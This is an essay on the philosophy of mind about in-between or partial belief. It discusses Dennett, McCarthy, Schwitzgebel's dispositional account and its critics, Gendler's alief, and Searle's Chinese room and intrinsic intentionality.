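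Dennett can be both a holist and a gradualist because the more connections a system has, the fewer things its states could be about. The same seems to be true of the girl. What she thinks about doctors would fit nurses, pharmacists and perhaps vets almost as well, and as she grows up she will learn things that rule these out.

Dennett borrows a comparison with secret codes from McCarthy. Suppose a message replaces each letter with another. If we have only one three-letter word, it could be "cat", "dog" or "sun". The more of the message we have, the fewer readings fit. McCarthy guessed that fewer than 15 letters, with the spaces between words shown, are usually enough to leave only one reading. He used this against Dennett's suggestion that two very different sets of beliefs might fit everything a person ever does. If beliefs are like codes in this way, even quite simple systems may have beliefs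 with definite contents, and only the very simplest would be as open to interpretation as the thermostat.

### McCarthy's small numbers

McCarthy was more willing than Dennett to attribute beliefs to thermostats. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he wrote that "machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs". The philosopher John Searle once asked him which beliefs his thermostat had. According to Searle's account, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), McCarthy said it had three, one for when the room is too hot, one for when it is too cold, and one for when it is just right. Searle called this his favourite exaggerated claim about computers.

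McCarthy meant it seriously. In *The Little Minds of Thinking Machines* (1983), he quotes the instructions for an electric blanket, which warn that if you put the control on a radiator, it will "think" the entire room is hot and make your bed too cold. He says the manufacturer was right to use the word because it helped customers use the blanket. Describing the control this way also means that it can be mistaken. But McCarthy wouldn't attribute more to a machine than its structure and behaviour warrant, so he sees no reason to say that a thermostat believes it is a thermostat.

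In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), McCarthy objects that Dennett demands too complete a set of attitudes. He isn't convinced, for example, that anything with beliefs must also have goals. He suspects that Dennett asks for so much to win over behaviourists, and compares this to starting the numbers at 2 to convince sceptics that numbers are useful. Mathematicians include 0 and 1 because the number system works better with them, even though we arguably don't need numbers to count nothing or a single thing. McCarthy puts the thermostat at 1 on this scale, or maybe 2.

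McCarthy and Dennett disagree about how many beliefs a thermostat can have and whether it can have several at once. McCarthy's three beliefs exclude each other, so his thermostat has only one belief at a time, which holists say is impossible. Dennett's thermostat can believe at once that the room is too cold, that the boiler is off, and that it should turn the boiler on if it wants the room warmer. Together with its desire for a warmer room, these beliefs explain why it turns the boiler on, which a single belief couldn't do.

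McCarthy can reply that prediction isn't the only reason for attributing a belief, since he thinks we also do it to express what we know about a machine's state. If someone says that the blanket control believes the room is cold, we know which of its three states it is in, whatever desires we attribute to it. A holist would answer that numbering the states would be just as informative, and that calling one of them a belief about the room requires more.

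The comparison with numbers also seems to count against the word "sorta". One is as much a number as a million is. If the thermostat is like the number one, it has very few beliefs, but each is a whole belief. For Dennett, the beliefs themselves change as the thermostat improves, and they aren't really about heat until it has enough connections to the world. McCarthy also accepts this kind of gradation, since he says that machines have some intellectual qualities "to differing extents", but his comparison doesn't illustrate it.

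He also has his own explanation of why it is sometimes so hard to say whether something has a belief. Suppose that a detailed theory T describes the wiring of the blanket control, and a simpler theory T′ describes what it believes. If T′ applies when the control is in state s, then T′ has a state s′ that corresponds to s. Some facts appear in both theories, such as whether the heater is on. If f stands for such a fact in T, and f′ for the same fact in T′, then:

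f(s) = f′(s′)

But T′ may also contain something, g′, that doesn't correspond to anything in T. The control's beliefs could be an example. Within T′, it may be clear that the control believes the room is cold. But if we ask exactly which arrangements of the wiring count as this belief, or what the control believes after someone drops it in the bath, there may be no answer, or only an arbitrary one.

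McCarthy thinks that philosophers often destroy useful concepts by demanding that they apply clearly in every possible situation. His view suggests another way to describe the baby who notices hidden toys but doesn't search for them. Perhaps the question of what she believes has no answer, not even that she half believes the toy is behind the screen, because our ordinary theory of beliefs and desires doesn't work well for babies her age.

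### What about the lectern?

If thermostats have beliefs, we might wonder what doesn't. In *True Believers*, which he gave as a lecture, Dennett applied the intentional stance to the lectern in the room. Suppose the lectern believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. We would then correctly predict that it will stay where it is.

Dennett says that the lectern isn't a believer, because we already knew it would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. By contrast, the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict what people, animals and computers will do. But this seems to make belief depend on how much the observer knows. Engineers can understand a thermostat without mentioning beliefs. Dennett takes from Robert Nozick the idea of Martians so intelligent that they could predict everything people do from the motions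 of particles. These Martians wouldn't need to mention beliefs to explain us either.

Dennett replies that these Martians would miss a real pattern, even though they could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors. The stockbroker could have placed the order through countless other movements and had the same effect on the market. This pattern exists whether or not anyone needs it to make predictions, and there is no such pattern in the case of the lectern.

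This excludes the lectern but includes many other things. Dennett says the strategy works on clams, which can be described as staying shut until they are convinced that danger has passed, and on apple trees, which can be described as more or less cautious about concluding that it is spring. It even works on lightning, which an electrician told him sometimes gets tricked into taking the second-best path to the ground. He admits that some of these attributions are dubious and others perhaps "outright frauds". But he refuses to separate things that really have beliefs from things that are merely useful to treat as if they did, because the strategy works at least a little on all of them.

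Dennett asks how much the strategy can predict, rather than drawing a line. His true believers are systems whose behaviour it predicts "reliably and voluminously". It predicts a thermostat reliably, but there is little to predict beyond when the thermostat will turn the boiler on and off. By contrast, if the US secretary of state announced that he was a paid agent of the KGB, we could immediately predict dozens of consequences, from a meeting between the president and the cabinet to letters in the newspapers. Dennett says that thermostats and people differ only in degree, but so greatly that understanding how a thermostat works tells us very little about how a person does.

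In 1971, Dennett wrote that it makes no difference to our predictions whether we say that a chess computer has beliefs or "belief-analogues". Adding "sorta" can make a difference, because we can use it to signal that we shouldn't predict too much. If a girl sorta believes that her father is a doctor, we can expect her to go to him with a cut knee, but we can't tell what she will say about a man selling pills from a van.

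## Can a state meet some conditions for belief and fail others?

The girl who says "Daddy is a doctor" is sincere and confident, and she will act on what she says if she cuts her knee, but she doesn't understand it. People can also fall short of believing something they fully understand.

Philosophers who disagree about what belief is still tend to expect the same things of a believer. Someone who believes something usually:

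- acts on it when it matters for something they want
- draws conclusions from it
- gives it up when the evidence turns against it
- says it sincerely, at least to themselves
- understands it

People often do some of these things but not others. Kaipeng, an imaginary convert to Stoicism, sincerely judges that death is not bad and can recite the arguments, but he trembles on the battlefield, and not only because he expects pain. Ellen, who studied Spanish for four years, readily says that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. Yet she correctly uses "anarquista" as masculine when the anarchist is a man, and doesn't notice the conflict. A driver may know exactly when to turn the wheel to get into her driveway but be unable to say when. And a father may say that his son is innocent, and reason and act as if he is, whatever the evidence against him.

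Would the father's conviction be a belief? In *The Revisability View of Belief*, Helton reports that many philosophers think a state must respond to evidence in some way to be a belief at all. This is stronger than the claim that beliefs ought to respond to evidence. Bortolotti, who counts delusions as beliefs, would presumably reject the stronger claim.

Philosophers also disagree about which condition matters most. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (2017), Schwitzgebel describes an intellectualist approach, on which sincerely endorsing a claim is enough, or nearly enough, for believing it. Someone who sincerely agrees that the working poor deserve as much respect as the well paid would believe it, no matter how she treats her cleaner. Schwitzgebel thinks that to fully believe it, she must also act accordingly. Most philosophers who study knowledge hold that anyone who knows something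 believes it, but *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, which Schwitzgebel wrote with Blake Myers-Schulz, argues that some people know things that they at most in-between believe.

### Belief as a cluster of dispositions

*A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2002) compares beliefs with character traits. A hot-tempered person gets angry over small things, takes a long time to cool off after a fight, and is easily frustrated. Schwitzgebel thinks that being hot-tempered is just having enough such tendencies, and that believing something is similar.

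These tendencies are dispositions. Roughly, an object has a disposition if it would do a certain thing, or would be likely to, in a certain condition. Salt is soluble because it will dissolve if someone puts it in water. Schwitzgebel divides the dispositions that go with believing that there is beer in the fridge into three kinds:

- Behavioural dispositions are tendencies to say and do things, such as offering a beer to a thirsty guest.
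- Phenomenal dispositions are tendencies to have conscious experiences, such as saying "There's beer in my fridge" silently to oneself, or feeling surprised when the shelf is empty.
- Cognitive dispositions are tendencies to enter other mental states, such as concluding that there is beer in the house.

Gilbert Ryle had given a similar account in 1949. According to Ryle, someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin will say so, skate warily, shudder and imagine disasters. Most readers think Ryle wanted to describe the mind in terms of behaviour alone, but Schwitzgebel doesn't. He discusses Galen Strawson's "weather watchers", imaginary creatures who have beliefs about the weather but can't act in any way. On Schwitzgebel's account they can still be believers, because they have the right experiences and draw the right conclusions.

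Schwitzgebel calls the set of dispositions typical of a belief its "stereotype". Someone who has all of these dispositions has the belief, and someone who has none does not. Between these extremes, it is more appropriate to say that someone has the belief the more of the dispositions they have and the more central those are to the stereotype. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. Even silently agreeing with a sentence isn't enough, because people sometimes agree with sentences they don't understand.

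How closely a person's dispositions must match those typical of a belief depends on why we are asking. Schwitzgebel describes a child who reads that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 and remembers it for a test, but isn't sure whether the Pilgrims were religious refugees, warriors or Native Americans. If we want to predict how she will do in a quiz on dates, we can say she believes what she read. But she won't conclude that Europeans landed at Plymouth Rock, and in a conversation about that we might say she doesn't believe what she read. Stich makes a similar point about Alice and "E = mc²". Schwitzgebel adds that the child's state of mind is the same in both conversations, and only the best way to describe it changes. So people with different purposes can at least agree about which dispositions she has.

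Some missing reactions don't count against a belief. Joe is so stingy with his beer that he won't offer any to a guest, or even admit that he has some. Nobody would say this weakens his belief that there is beer in his fridge. Schwitzgebel excuses Joe because such dispositions hold only when other things are equal. He doubts that anyone could write a rule for which lapses to excuse, but it helps to ask whether the person is likely to depart from the belief's profile in other ways. Once the guest leaves, Joe will act like anyone else who has beer in the fridge. If he understood the question, had no reason to lie and still denied having beer, we would expect other departures too.

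### Juliet and the old phone number

Schwitzgebel's best-known example is Juliet, a white American philosophy professor from *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*. She has studied the research on race and intelligence, finds the case for equality convincing, and often argues for it sincerely and well. Yet when she looks at a new class, the black students never look bright to her. An insightful comment from a black student surprises her more than one from a white or Asian student would, though her black students make such comments just as often. These reactions affect her grading, and she needs more evidence to be convinced that a black job applicant is intelligent. She may know all this about herself and be trying to change.

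Does Juliet believe that all races are equally intelligent? Philosophers have given four simple answers in cases like hers, and Schwitzgebel rejects all of them.

1. She believes it. Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler think that belief is what governs our thoughtful responses, not our habits. Schwitzgebel objects that this leaves out how she treats people, which is what her students most need to know.
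2. She believes that the races are not equal. David Hunter holds that people can have "alienated" beliefs, which they themselves judge to be false. Schwitzgebel feels the pull of this answer, but says it leaves out what Juliet argues for and how she reasons when she stops to think.
3. Her belief changes with the situation. Darrell Rowbottom gives an answer of this kind. Schwitzgebel asks what she believes while she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about race at all.
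4. She believes both. This seems to be Brie Gertler's view. Schwitzgebel compares it to saying that a computer is both reliable and unreliable. We would need to add when it is reliable and when it isn't, and once we have done so, there is no need to repeat the contradiction.

Schwitzgebel says that his computer is almost always stable, except right after he has printed something. If his son wants to play games on it during a flight, Schwitzgebel can say that it is stable. If a friend wants to use it to print her dissertation, he should say that it isn't. Similarly, if we only want to know which side Juliet would take in a debate, we can say that she believes in equality, but if one black student is advising another about whether to take her class, we can say that she doesn't. To give a careful general description, we have to specify what she does in which circumstances rather than answer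 "yes" or "no".

Schwitzgebel thinks we could know everything relevant about Juliet and still be unable to classify her either way. Once we have described all her dispositions, there is no further question about what she really believes.

When a memory fades, as with the surname that Schwitzgebel gradually forgot, the dispositions are missing rather than in conflict. Similarly, by the time he wrote about the phone number of his last apartment in Berkeley, he could recall it only with a prompt.

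It isn't quite right to say either that he believes this was his number or that he doesn't. He couldn't produce it if he needed to call his old apartment, but with the right prompt he would be sure of it. Depending on the prompt, he is either very confident or has no idea, rather than moderately confident. Unlike Juliet, he has no tendency to treat a competing claim as true.

### Two people who score six out of ten

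Even if people can match part of a profile, there is a problem with giving them a score for it, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the typical profile for believing that the dog next door is harmless consists of just ten dispositions. Anna has read about the breed and is convinced that the dog is harmless, but a dog bit her when she was small. Bert's wife has persuaded him that the dog is dangerous, but he grew up with dogs and forgets this as soon as he sees one.

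| Disposition | Kind | Anna | Bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the dog is harmless, when asked | Behavioural | Yes | No |
| Objects when someone calls it dangerous | Behavioural | Yes | No |
| Thinks "That dog is harmless" when considering the matter | Phenomenal | Yes | No |
| Concludes that the postman is in no danger | Cognitive | Yes | No |
| Would be surprised to hear that it had bitten someone | Phenomenal | Yes | Yes |
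| Doesn't bother to warn visitors | Behavioural | Yes | Yes |
| Walks past it without speeding up | Behavioural | No | Yes |
| Feels calm when it runs up | Phenomenal | No | Yes |
| Reaches down to stroke it | Behavioural | No | Yes |
| Lets a small child play with it | Behavioural | No | Yes |

Anna and Bert both score six out of ten, but they share only two of these dispositions. The neighbours should ask Anna if they need someone to defend the dog at a public hearing and Bert if they need someone to feed it while they are away, but they couldn't work that out from the scores.

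The score also depends on how much each disposition counts. If the first four count double, the total is fourteen, and Anna gets ten (about 71%) while Bert gets six (about 43%). If the last four count double instead, the scores are reversed. Even without weights, Anna would have seven out of eleven if we replaced "says that the dog is harmless" with "tells friends that it is harmless" and "tells strangers that it is harmless".

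Neither of them has to be 60% confident that the dog is harmless, either. Anna might pay 95 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is. Bert, thinking of what his wife told him, might pay only 20. If we judged his confidence by how he acts around the dog instead, it would be close to 100%. Someone who was 60% confident would differ from both of them. He would say that the dog is probably harmless, hesitate at the gate, and be only mildly surprised to hear that it had bitten someone.

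Schwitzgebel counts low confidence as one way of matching a profile only in part. As Joe becomes less sure that he has any beer, he will say "Let me check" instead of offering one to a guest. But a partial match can also have other causes.

### Can confidence explain these cases?

Rowbottom (2007), in *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief*, argues that it can, because people can be more confident in one context than in another. He writes D(p, B) for someone's confidence in a claim p when their background information is B. With different information, B₁, the same person might consistently have:

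D(p, B) = 0 and D(p, B₁) = 1

Rowbottom suggests that in-between believing might just be confidence that is very sensitive to context. Ellen's case fits this well. When "anarquista" comes to mind, she has no confidence that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, but otherwise she is sure of it.

Rowbottom also discusses Antonio, whom Schwitzgebel describes as sometimes sure that God exists, such as during a church service, and at other times equally sure that God doesn't. Schwitzgebel relies on what Antonio feels. But as Frank Ramsey pointed out in 1926, people have no strong feelings about things they take for granted, so the strength of a feeling is a poor measure of confidence. Rowbottom thinks we should look at how Antonio would bet. If his bets changed with his mood, he would still have confidence, though it would be unstable and probably irrational.

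Schwitzgebel's question about the lawn is a fair reply, but Rowbottom could answer that Juliet's overall attitude is given by how confident she would be in every context, taken together. She has this attitude even while mowing the lawn, just as she has her other dispositions. But the attitude would then be a set of confidence levels across contexts, which is closer to Schwitzgebel's view than to the idea of confidence as a single point on a scale from 0 to 1.

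Schwitzgebel's other reply is harder to answer. Suppose a black student writes an essay arguing that the races are equally intelligent. Juliet might agree with its conclusion but give it a lower grade than it deserves. She would then be judging that the races are equal while reacting as if they weren't, in the same context and at the same moment.

Rowbottom also has three objections to the dispositional account itself. He counts nine dispositions in Ryle's description of the skater and imagines a prankster who has only five of them. The prankster skates warily and shudders, but he doesn't warn anyone, because he would love to see someone fall in. Yet the prankster is surely certain that the ice is thin. Schwitzgebel can excuse the prankster just as he excuses Joe, as Rowbottom partly acknowledges.

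Rowbottom's second objection is that all beliefs would be in-between. His example is the surname of a man called Konstantin, which Schwitzgebel once knew well and gradually forgot. Even when the two men lived across the hall from each other, Schwitzgebel wouldn't have remembered the surname if he had been blind drunk. Schwitzgebel can again appeal to excuses, since he says we don't count a momentary blackout against Joe. Being drunk is a temporary condition that affects almost everything a person can do, while someone who has forgotten a surname is otherwise perfectly well.

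Finally, Rowbottom asks how anyone could measure what proportion of the dispositions a person has if the list of dispositions has no end. Schwitzgebel admits that the list can go on indefinitely and speaks of a proportion only "roughly", so he has no exact answer. But this is a serious problem only for someone who wants a score, and the example of Anna and Bert shows that a score wouldn't be very informative.

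### Stored but hard to reach

Representationalists explain the same cases by distinguishing what a mind has stored from what it can use at a given moment. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, say that the name "Konstantin" must still be somewhere in the brain, because a hint can bring it back. They suggest that Antonio has two conflicting beliefs, one of which becomes active in church. They think Juliet believes in equality but also has an unconscious state that affects her reactions. Other representationalists think she has two contradictory beliefs, stored separately, and that she uses one when she talks and plans and the other when she reacts quickly.

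This approach also makes some strange questions easier to answer. Does someone who believes that there are eight planets also believe that there are fewer than 127? If she has stored both claims, she should confirm both quickly, but if she has stored only the first, she has to work out the second, which should take longer. Psychologists can therefore use reaction times to investigate the question, though these won't settle every case, because people can take a while to recall something they have stored, such as an old password.

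Representationalists also appeal to experiments in which the form of a belief seems to matter. Jerome Bruner and colleagues (1956) found that people asked to pick the spades and clubs from a deck work faster and make fewer mistakes than people asked to pick the cards that are not diamonds and not hearts. Both groups have to pick the same cards. The obvious explanation is that the second group represents the task using "not", so it has to take an extra step with each card. A dispositionalist can say that the two groups have different dispositions, but this doesn't explain why their dispositions differ.

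In a study by Carlo Reverberi and colleagues (2012), people read sentences such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8". They then saw a "3" too briefly to be aware of it, which made them quicker to respond to an "8". Showing them an "8" in the same way didn't make them quicker to respond to a "3". This suggests that the form of the sentence led them to draw a conclusion unconsciously.

In the best-known of these experiments, on how beliefs change, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith (1959) had people do a very boring task, turning knobs for a long time, and then asked them to tell the next participant that it was fun. They paid some people $1 for this and others $20. Those paid $1 later said they had enjoyed the task more. The usual explanation is that people paid $20 had a good reason to lie, but those paid $1 had lied for almost nothing, which conflicted with their belief that they were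 decent people, and they relieved the discomfort by coming to believe that the task had been fun.

Representationalists use this to explain another of Schwitzgebel's cases. Geraldine suspects that her teenage son smokes marijuana, but usually denies it, even to herself. Schwitzgebel adds, as a realistic detail, that over lunch she criticises a friend's parenting because the friend's daughter uses drugs. If Geraldine has two conflicting beliefs about her son, and the conversation brings up both, she might criticise her friend to relieve the discomfort.

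In *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016), Schwitzgebel replies that cognitive science is still too unsettled to commit to any such picture of the mind. He says he would give up dispositionalism if scientists found the particular structure people have when they believe their daughter is at school. In a more recent chapter, *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, he adds that representationalists have trouble specifying which representation causes an action. For example, they would have to say whether Ruth gets up to fetch a beer because she has stored "There's beer in the fridge", "There's beer in the fridge door" or "There are at least three bottles in the fridge".

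The experiments are good evidence that structured representations help produce what people do and say, but weaker evidence that a belief is such a representation. Festinger and Carlsmith measured belief by asking people how much they had enjoyed the task. A dispositionalist can accept the whole representational explanation and say that it describes how people's dispositional profiles change. Schwitzgebel wrote in 2002 that he wanted to supplement representational accounts, not replace them. His critics answer that if representations fully explain what people do and say, there is no reason to say that the belief is the profile.

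Representationalists also have to decide when someone can use a stored representation well enough to count as believing it. A name might come to mind at once, after some effort, after a hint, or only once in a lifetime. Moore and Botterill say that no general rule is needed for when a person really believes something, and that having a belief "is not always a simple yes-or-no matter". Although they reject Schwitzgebel's account of belief, they agree with him that some people are in between believing and not believing. On their view, a representation can be completely present while the person's ability to use it varies.

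### Does every belief have a typical profile?

Moore and Botterill's main objection starts from a point that Davidson also relied on, that how people act on a belief depends on what else they believe and want. Socrates drank from his cup although he believed that it contained hemlock. Someone who believes that it is 6.30 in the morning may leap out of bed to catch a train, go back to sleep or, on a battlefield, do something else.

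Moore and Botterill conclude that hardly any beliefs have a typical profile. The belief that there is beer in the fridge seems to have one only because so many people like beer. A person who thought that alcohol contaminated the house would throw the bottles out. Moore and Botterill compare Schwitzgebel's account to defining the distance between two places by the travel time between them, which depends on whether one walks or drives. On their view, beliefs are information, and people's dispositions are among the effects of having it.

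Schwitzgebel discussed an older version of this objection, by Roderick Chisholm, in 2002. It is a problem for anyone who wants to define belief without mentioning other mental states. Schwitzgebel doesn't want to do that, so he can mention Ruth's desire for a beer in describing when she would go to the fridge.

Moore and Botterill reply that the list would then become hopelessly long, with a different entry for every desire and situation. It would be long, but Schwitzgebel doesn't claim that anyone has the whole list in mind, only that people can tell which reactions fit a belief when they come across them. Most people can do this for the man who throws the bottles out. Given what he thinks about alcohol, we would expect him to do that if he believed there was beer in the fridge.

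Their objection is stronger for beliefs that seldom affect what anyone does, such as the belief that Napoleon died on St Helena. They say the typical profile for this belief would contain little more than a tendency to say so when one wants to be informative. But they consider only what people would say. On Schwitzgebel's account, people who believe this would also conclude that Napoleon didn't die in Paris, and would be surprised to read that he spent his last days there. The profile is still thinner than the one for beer, but a person could match it in part, as would a schoolboy who can repeat the sentence but thinks St Helena is a hospital in Paris.

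### Naming new kinds of state

Another view is that people in these cases are in some state other than belief. The anthropologist Dan Sperber proposed this for ideas that people accept without fully understanding. He thought such a person has an ordinary belief that a statement is true, perhaps because a teacher or a priest made it, but that the statement is too unclear in her mind to give her an ordinary belief about its subject. The student who is certain that "Boron is a chemical element" is true would have a complete belief about the sentence and a half-understood idea about boron.

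The philosopher François Recanati replied in 1997 that half-understood ideas can have definite contents, because people can rely on others for the meanings of their words. When the student uses the word "boron", she means whatever her chemistry teacher means by it. Recanati therefore saw no need for a separate kind of attitude, since she believes that boron is an element in the same way that she believes anything else, although she understands it poorly. Neither Sperber nor Recanati has to say that she partly believes it, but a dispositionalist can, because she has some of the dispositional profile but draws few of the conclusions.

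Gendler proposed a new kind of state, "alief", to account for people like Juliet. She describes it as more primitive than belief, unconscious, and able to produce behaviour in combination with what a person wants. One of her examples is a hiker on a sturdy, transparent platform over the Grand Canyon who trembles but sincerely denies that he is afraid. According to Gendler, he believes that he is safe, and an alief makes him tremble. Juliet would likewise have egalitarian beliefs and racist aliefs.

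Gendler separates beliefs from aliefs mainly because beliefs change in response to evidence and aliefs change only through habit. Schwitzgebel thinks this exaggerates the difference. On his first day parking in a new lot, he may set off in the right direction after work without thinking about it. By contrast, many liberals would be slow to change their minds about racial equality if good evidence against it appeared, because their belief in it is so closely tied to their politics. If he is right, responding to evidence can't be what makes Juliet's considered opinion a belief and her reactions something else.

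Thompson (2016), in *Believe It or Not*, has a more general worry. If a conflict between what people say and what they do is enough to justify adding alief to the list of mental states, he argues, similar reasons would justify adding many others. He recommends looking first at the kinds that philosophers already have:

- judgments that a person makes after weighing the evidence
- explicit beliefs, which a person can report immediately
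- implicit beliefs, which guide behaviour and which a person could become aware of
- tacit beliefs, such as that 1,567,885 is an odd number, which a person would have to work out
- states that help to produce beliefs but that a person can't become aware of or reason with, which Stich called "subdoxastic"

Thompson doesn't think we need a new kind of state to explain a conflict between Juliet's considered judgment and one of her implicit beliefs.

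Thompson distinguishes the kinds of belief on his list largely by how easily people can report them and how much people use them in reasoning. Both come in degrees. Explicit beliefs are integrated with other beliefs "to a high degree", and implicit ones "to some degree". Juliet's expectation that a black student won't say anything clever would probably count as implicit, since she can notice it and admit to it. But if she noticed it less and less, and could no longer reason with it, it would become more like one of Stich's subdoxastic states, and it is hard to see when she would stop believing it.

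## Can anything come close to being a mental state without being one?

Juliet's expectations about her students may fade until she can no longer notice them or reason with them, but they are still states of a person who believes many other things. Dennett also applies "sorta" to much simpler things, such as a computer's processor or a part of a brain. Some philosophers object that these things don't come even slightly close to believing anything, because nothing they do leads towards belief.

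The objection differs from author to author, but the versions follow roughly this pattern:

1. Something can come close to being a belief only if it and beliefs are on the same scale, with beliefs at or near the top.
2. Every belief has a certain feature, such as being about something or belonging to a conscious subject.
3. This feature doesn't come in degrees, and things that lack it aren't on any scale that leads up to it.
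4. So nothing that lacks the feature comes close to being a belief.

Different versions of the argument use different features, but the girl who says "Daddy is a doctor" almost certainly has each of them, since she is a conscious, living person talking about her father. So even if the argument is sound, it doesn't show that she can't partly believe what she says. It applies to thermostats, processors and parts of brains, and perhaps to frogs.

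### Close to 10, but not close to being even

The third step requires more than a sharp boundary, because even if belief is all or nothing, a state that isn't a belief can come close to being one. A number is either 10 or it isn't, but 9.99 is much closer to 10 than 7 is. Similarly, someone who thinks that Mrs. T's belief ended with one particular loss can still say that, just after that loss, she was close to believing that McKinley was assassinated.

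The number 9 is close to being 10, but it is no closer to being even than 3 is. To support the third step, a critic has to show that being about something, or being conscious, is like being even and not like being 10.

Something can also be close to a belief in two ways. Saccharin does much of what sugar does in a cup of coffee, but there is no sugar in it. Nobody can cross a river on a half-built bridge, but it is well on the way to being a bridge. So something can do much of what a belief does without being a belief to any degree, and perhaps something can be partly a belief without doing much of what a belief does.

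An engineer who says that a processor "sorta understands" addition needs only the first kind of closeness. Dennett usually wants the second kind as well. He can move from the first to the second because he thinks that being a believer just is behaving in ways we can predict from the intentional stance. Dispositionalists can take a similar step, provided that the state produces the right experiences and conclusions as well as the right behaviour. Critics who think that a belief needs something else will say that Dennett has only described closer and closer imitations of belief, as saccharin imitates sugar.

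### Thirsty lawns and Chinese stories

Jafarov (2019), in *Intentionality and Perception*, explains Searle's version with three of Searle's examples. A man who hasn't drunk anything all day is thirsty. A lawn that nobody has watered for a week is "thirsty" too. The French sentence "j'ai grand soif" means "I am very thirsty".

A thirsty man wants water, and his desire is about water in its own right. Philosophers call this original intentionality, and Searle calls it "intrinsic". A French sentence about thirst has derived intentionality, because it is about thirst only through the way French speakers use it. When we call a lawn thirsty, we are just describing how it absorbs water, which Searle calls "as-if" intentionality. The lawn's thirst isn't about anything, and drying out further doesn't bring the lawn any closer to wanting water.

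Searle had already applied this idea to computers. Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written a program that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. The program could answer that he didn't eat it, even though that isn't in the story.

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines doing the program's job himself. He is locked in a room with stories and questions in Chinese, which he can't read. He has rules in English for choosing which Chinese symbols to hand back in response to the ones he is given. With practice, his answers become as good as a native speaker's. But he doesn't understand the stories, or even know that they are about restaurants. He concludes that the program doesn't understand them either, since it has nothing that he lacks.

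Searle expected people to reply that understanding comes in degrees, and he agrees that it does. He understands English well, French less well, German even less, and Chinese not at all. But he says a computer's understanding isn't "partial or incomplete; it is zero". On this view, Schank could have improved his program's answers from hopeless to perfect without raising its understanding above zero.

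Suppose somebody slips a picture of a hamburger under the door of Searle's Chinese room, along with the Chinese word for "hamburger". Searle would now understand one word of Chinese, which is only slightly more than none. But he could learn it only because he can already think about hamburgers. The example shows that a person's understanding of a language can start small, but it doesn't show that thinking itself can start that way.

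A common reply to Searle is that he is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This answer isn't conclusive. People digest food without knowing any chemistry, so a process can go on inside someone who doesn't know what it achieves. Perhaps understanding could too. Searle finds this absurd, and many people would agree. But his example is better evidence that someone can follow the rules without understanding Chinese than that the whole system understands nothing.

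Searle also argues that anyone who rejects his distinction must say that everything has a mind, because everything obeys the laws of nature and so behaves as if it were following rules. Jafarov thinks this is unfair to Dennett, who doesn't think a lectern has beliefs. But Dennett does refuse to separate real beliefs from as-if ones. Veit (2022), in *Revisiting the Intentionality All-Stars*, quotes him as saying there is "no theoretically motivated threshold" between the two.

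The lack of a threshold between thermostats and people doesn't make them alike. But when Dennett says there is no threshold, he assumes that they are on the same scale. Searle denies this, so Dennett needs a separate argument for it.

### The coin-testing machine

Dennett's argument starts with the coin tester in an American drinks machine. When someone puts in a quarter, the device enters a state Dennett calls Q and accepts the coin. Sometimes it also enters Q when someone puts in a worthless metal disc, and we say it has made a mistake. Accepting the disc is a mistake only because the people who built and use the machine want it to accept quarters, not because of anything inside the device.

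Now suppose someone ships the device to Panama. Dennett learned from a coin dealer that drinks machines can't distinguish US quarters from Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984, because American mints made both from the same stock. The device would accept the Panamanian coins, and an American quarter would count as a fake. Its inner state would now mean "quarter-balboa" instead of "US quarter", though nothing inside the device had changed.

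Dennett says that if the local Pepsi franchise chose the device for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, the meaning would change immediately, and the device would be right about the very first one it accepted. If the device arrived in Panama by accident, its first acceptance wouldn't mean anything, but later ones would as soon as someone saw that it was useful and put it to work.

Dennett first suggested this example while discussing a draft chapter by Fodor about how inner states can misrepresent things. Fodor immediately replied that it was irrelevant because, he said, Searle is right that artefacts have only derived intentionality. This surprised Dennett, who had assumed Fodor was on his side against Searle.

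Dennett agrees with Fodor about the device. But he thinks people are just more sophisticated devices of the same kind, and he defends this with a story about a robot. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to spend the next four hundred years unconscious in a refrigerated capsule. You build a robot to carry the capsule and protect it. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger, make its own plans, and decide when to cooperate with other robots. It might even take up projects you would have hated.

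Dennett says that, according to Searle and Fodor, the robot would only be planning and deciding in an as-if sense, because you built it for your own purposes. But Richard Dawkins describes people as "survival machines" that evolution has built to preserve their genes. If the robot's thoughts have only derived intentionality because it was built for a purpose, then so do ours. Dennett accepts this conclusion and says that if anything has original intentionality, it is natural selection, which doesn't represent anything.

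Jafarov objects that Dennett confuses two meanings of "derived". French speakers give "j'ai grand soif" its meaning by using it to communicate. Our genes helped to produce our minds, but they didn't give our thoughts meaning in this way. Similarly, even if a woman inherited her voice from her mother, it doesn't follow that her mother decides what she means when she speaks.

Jafarov is right that producing something is different from giving it a meaning. But the same distinction applies to the robot. You built the robot, but you are asleep, and nobody uses its inner states to communicate. They help it find energy and avoid danger, much as our thoughts help us. If a thought doesn't get its meaning from whatever produced the thinker, the robot's thoughts needn't get theirs from you.

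Dretske, who shared many of Searle's doubts about computers, partly accepted this. He told Dennett that an artefact could acquire original intentionality by learning from its environment, but couldn't have it when first built. Fodor, objecting to Dretske's theory of how thoughts get their meaning, asked when the learning would end and original intentionality begin, and whether someone blows a whistle. But if learning does produce original intentionality, and there is no precise moment when it does so, there may be a period in which the artefact neither clearly has it nor clearly lacks it.

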